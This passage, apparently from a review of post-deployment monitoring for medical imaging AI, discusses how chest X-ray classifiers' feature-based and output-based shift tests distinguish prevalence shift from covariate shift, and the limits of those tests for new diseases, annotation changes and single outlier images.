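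A few labels would resolve much of this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) holds that detecting a change in prevalence requires true labels from before and after deployment, though it accepts that some methods can estimate the change from unlabelled data under additional assumptions. Roschewitz and colleagues avoid labels because a confirmed diagnosis, such as a biopsy result, can take weeks. Their method could give a provisional answer in the meantime. If doctors then confirmed the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen patients, they would expect to find about 30 with pneumonia in an outbreak and about 10 if the scanner were misleading, a large enough difference to tell the two apart.

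### Related evidence from 2026

No independent group appears to have rerun the labelling step. The closest check is *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), which altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and contrast changes, and monitored two public classifiers. A test on the features raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, compared with 52% for a test on the outputs. This supports using features to find changes in the images.

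A shift in the features may have little effect on the classifier's predictions. Badea and colleagues constructed six changes that moved the features only in directions that don't affect the classifier's output. The feature test detected all six, although the predictions stayed the same to within rounding error. Across the 30 alterations, measures based on the outputs predicted the damage to the classifier's probabilities better than the feature measures did. A hospital that receives the label "covariate shift" should therefore check whether the classifier has become less accurate before paying for a repair.

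The feature test can also miss changes that fall entirely outside the main directions of variation it keeps. Badea and colleagues kept 64 directions, and when they changed the features only outside those, the test detected no shift in six attempts. The method of Roschewitz and colleagues keeps 32, so it must have the same limitation, though real scanner changes may rarely fall entirely outside those directions.

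### New diseases and individual patients

All the tests used diagnoses that were already among the classifier's classes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* treats the arrival of a new class, such as COVID-19 among cases of bacterial pneumonia, as a separate kind of shift, but the method has no label for it. Suppose 50 of 500 patients have a new lung disease and the classifier flags 40 of them as pneumonia. The other 450 patients have the usual 10% prevalence of pneumonia and produce about 77 flags. The classifier then flags 23% of all patients, and the rough formula gives a pneumonia prevalence of 19% instead of the true 9%. Depending on how much the features differ, the method would report a prevalence shift, a covariate shift or a mixture, none of which would prompt the hospital to add a class.

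"Covariate shift" is also a broad label that covers both new scanners and new patient populations. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding records such as age, sex and scanner model to tell them apart. Castro and colleagues describe two other kinds of shift. A known disease may start to look different, which the method would probably also count as covariate shift. Doctors may also change how they assign the diagnosis, which the method cannot detect because the images and outputs stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* addresses that problem by comparing labels and testing models across hospitals, which requires labels from both hospitals.

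A label for the whole batch isn't enough to judge any one patient's image. In the outbreak, a correct label of "prevalence shift" justifies adjusting every probability, but it doesn't show which of the 500 patients are sick. The batch tests would also miss a single unreadable X-ray, since one image in 500 can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap by at most 0.002. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) explain in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that data drift calls for action on the model, such as retraining or withdrawing it, whereas an isolated outlier calls for action on that input alone. A department that takes 50 X-rays a day would also need ten days to collect 500, and it would still need some way to judge each image as it arrived.
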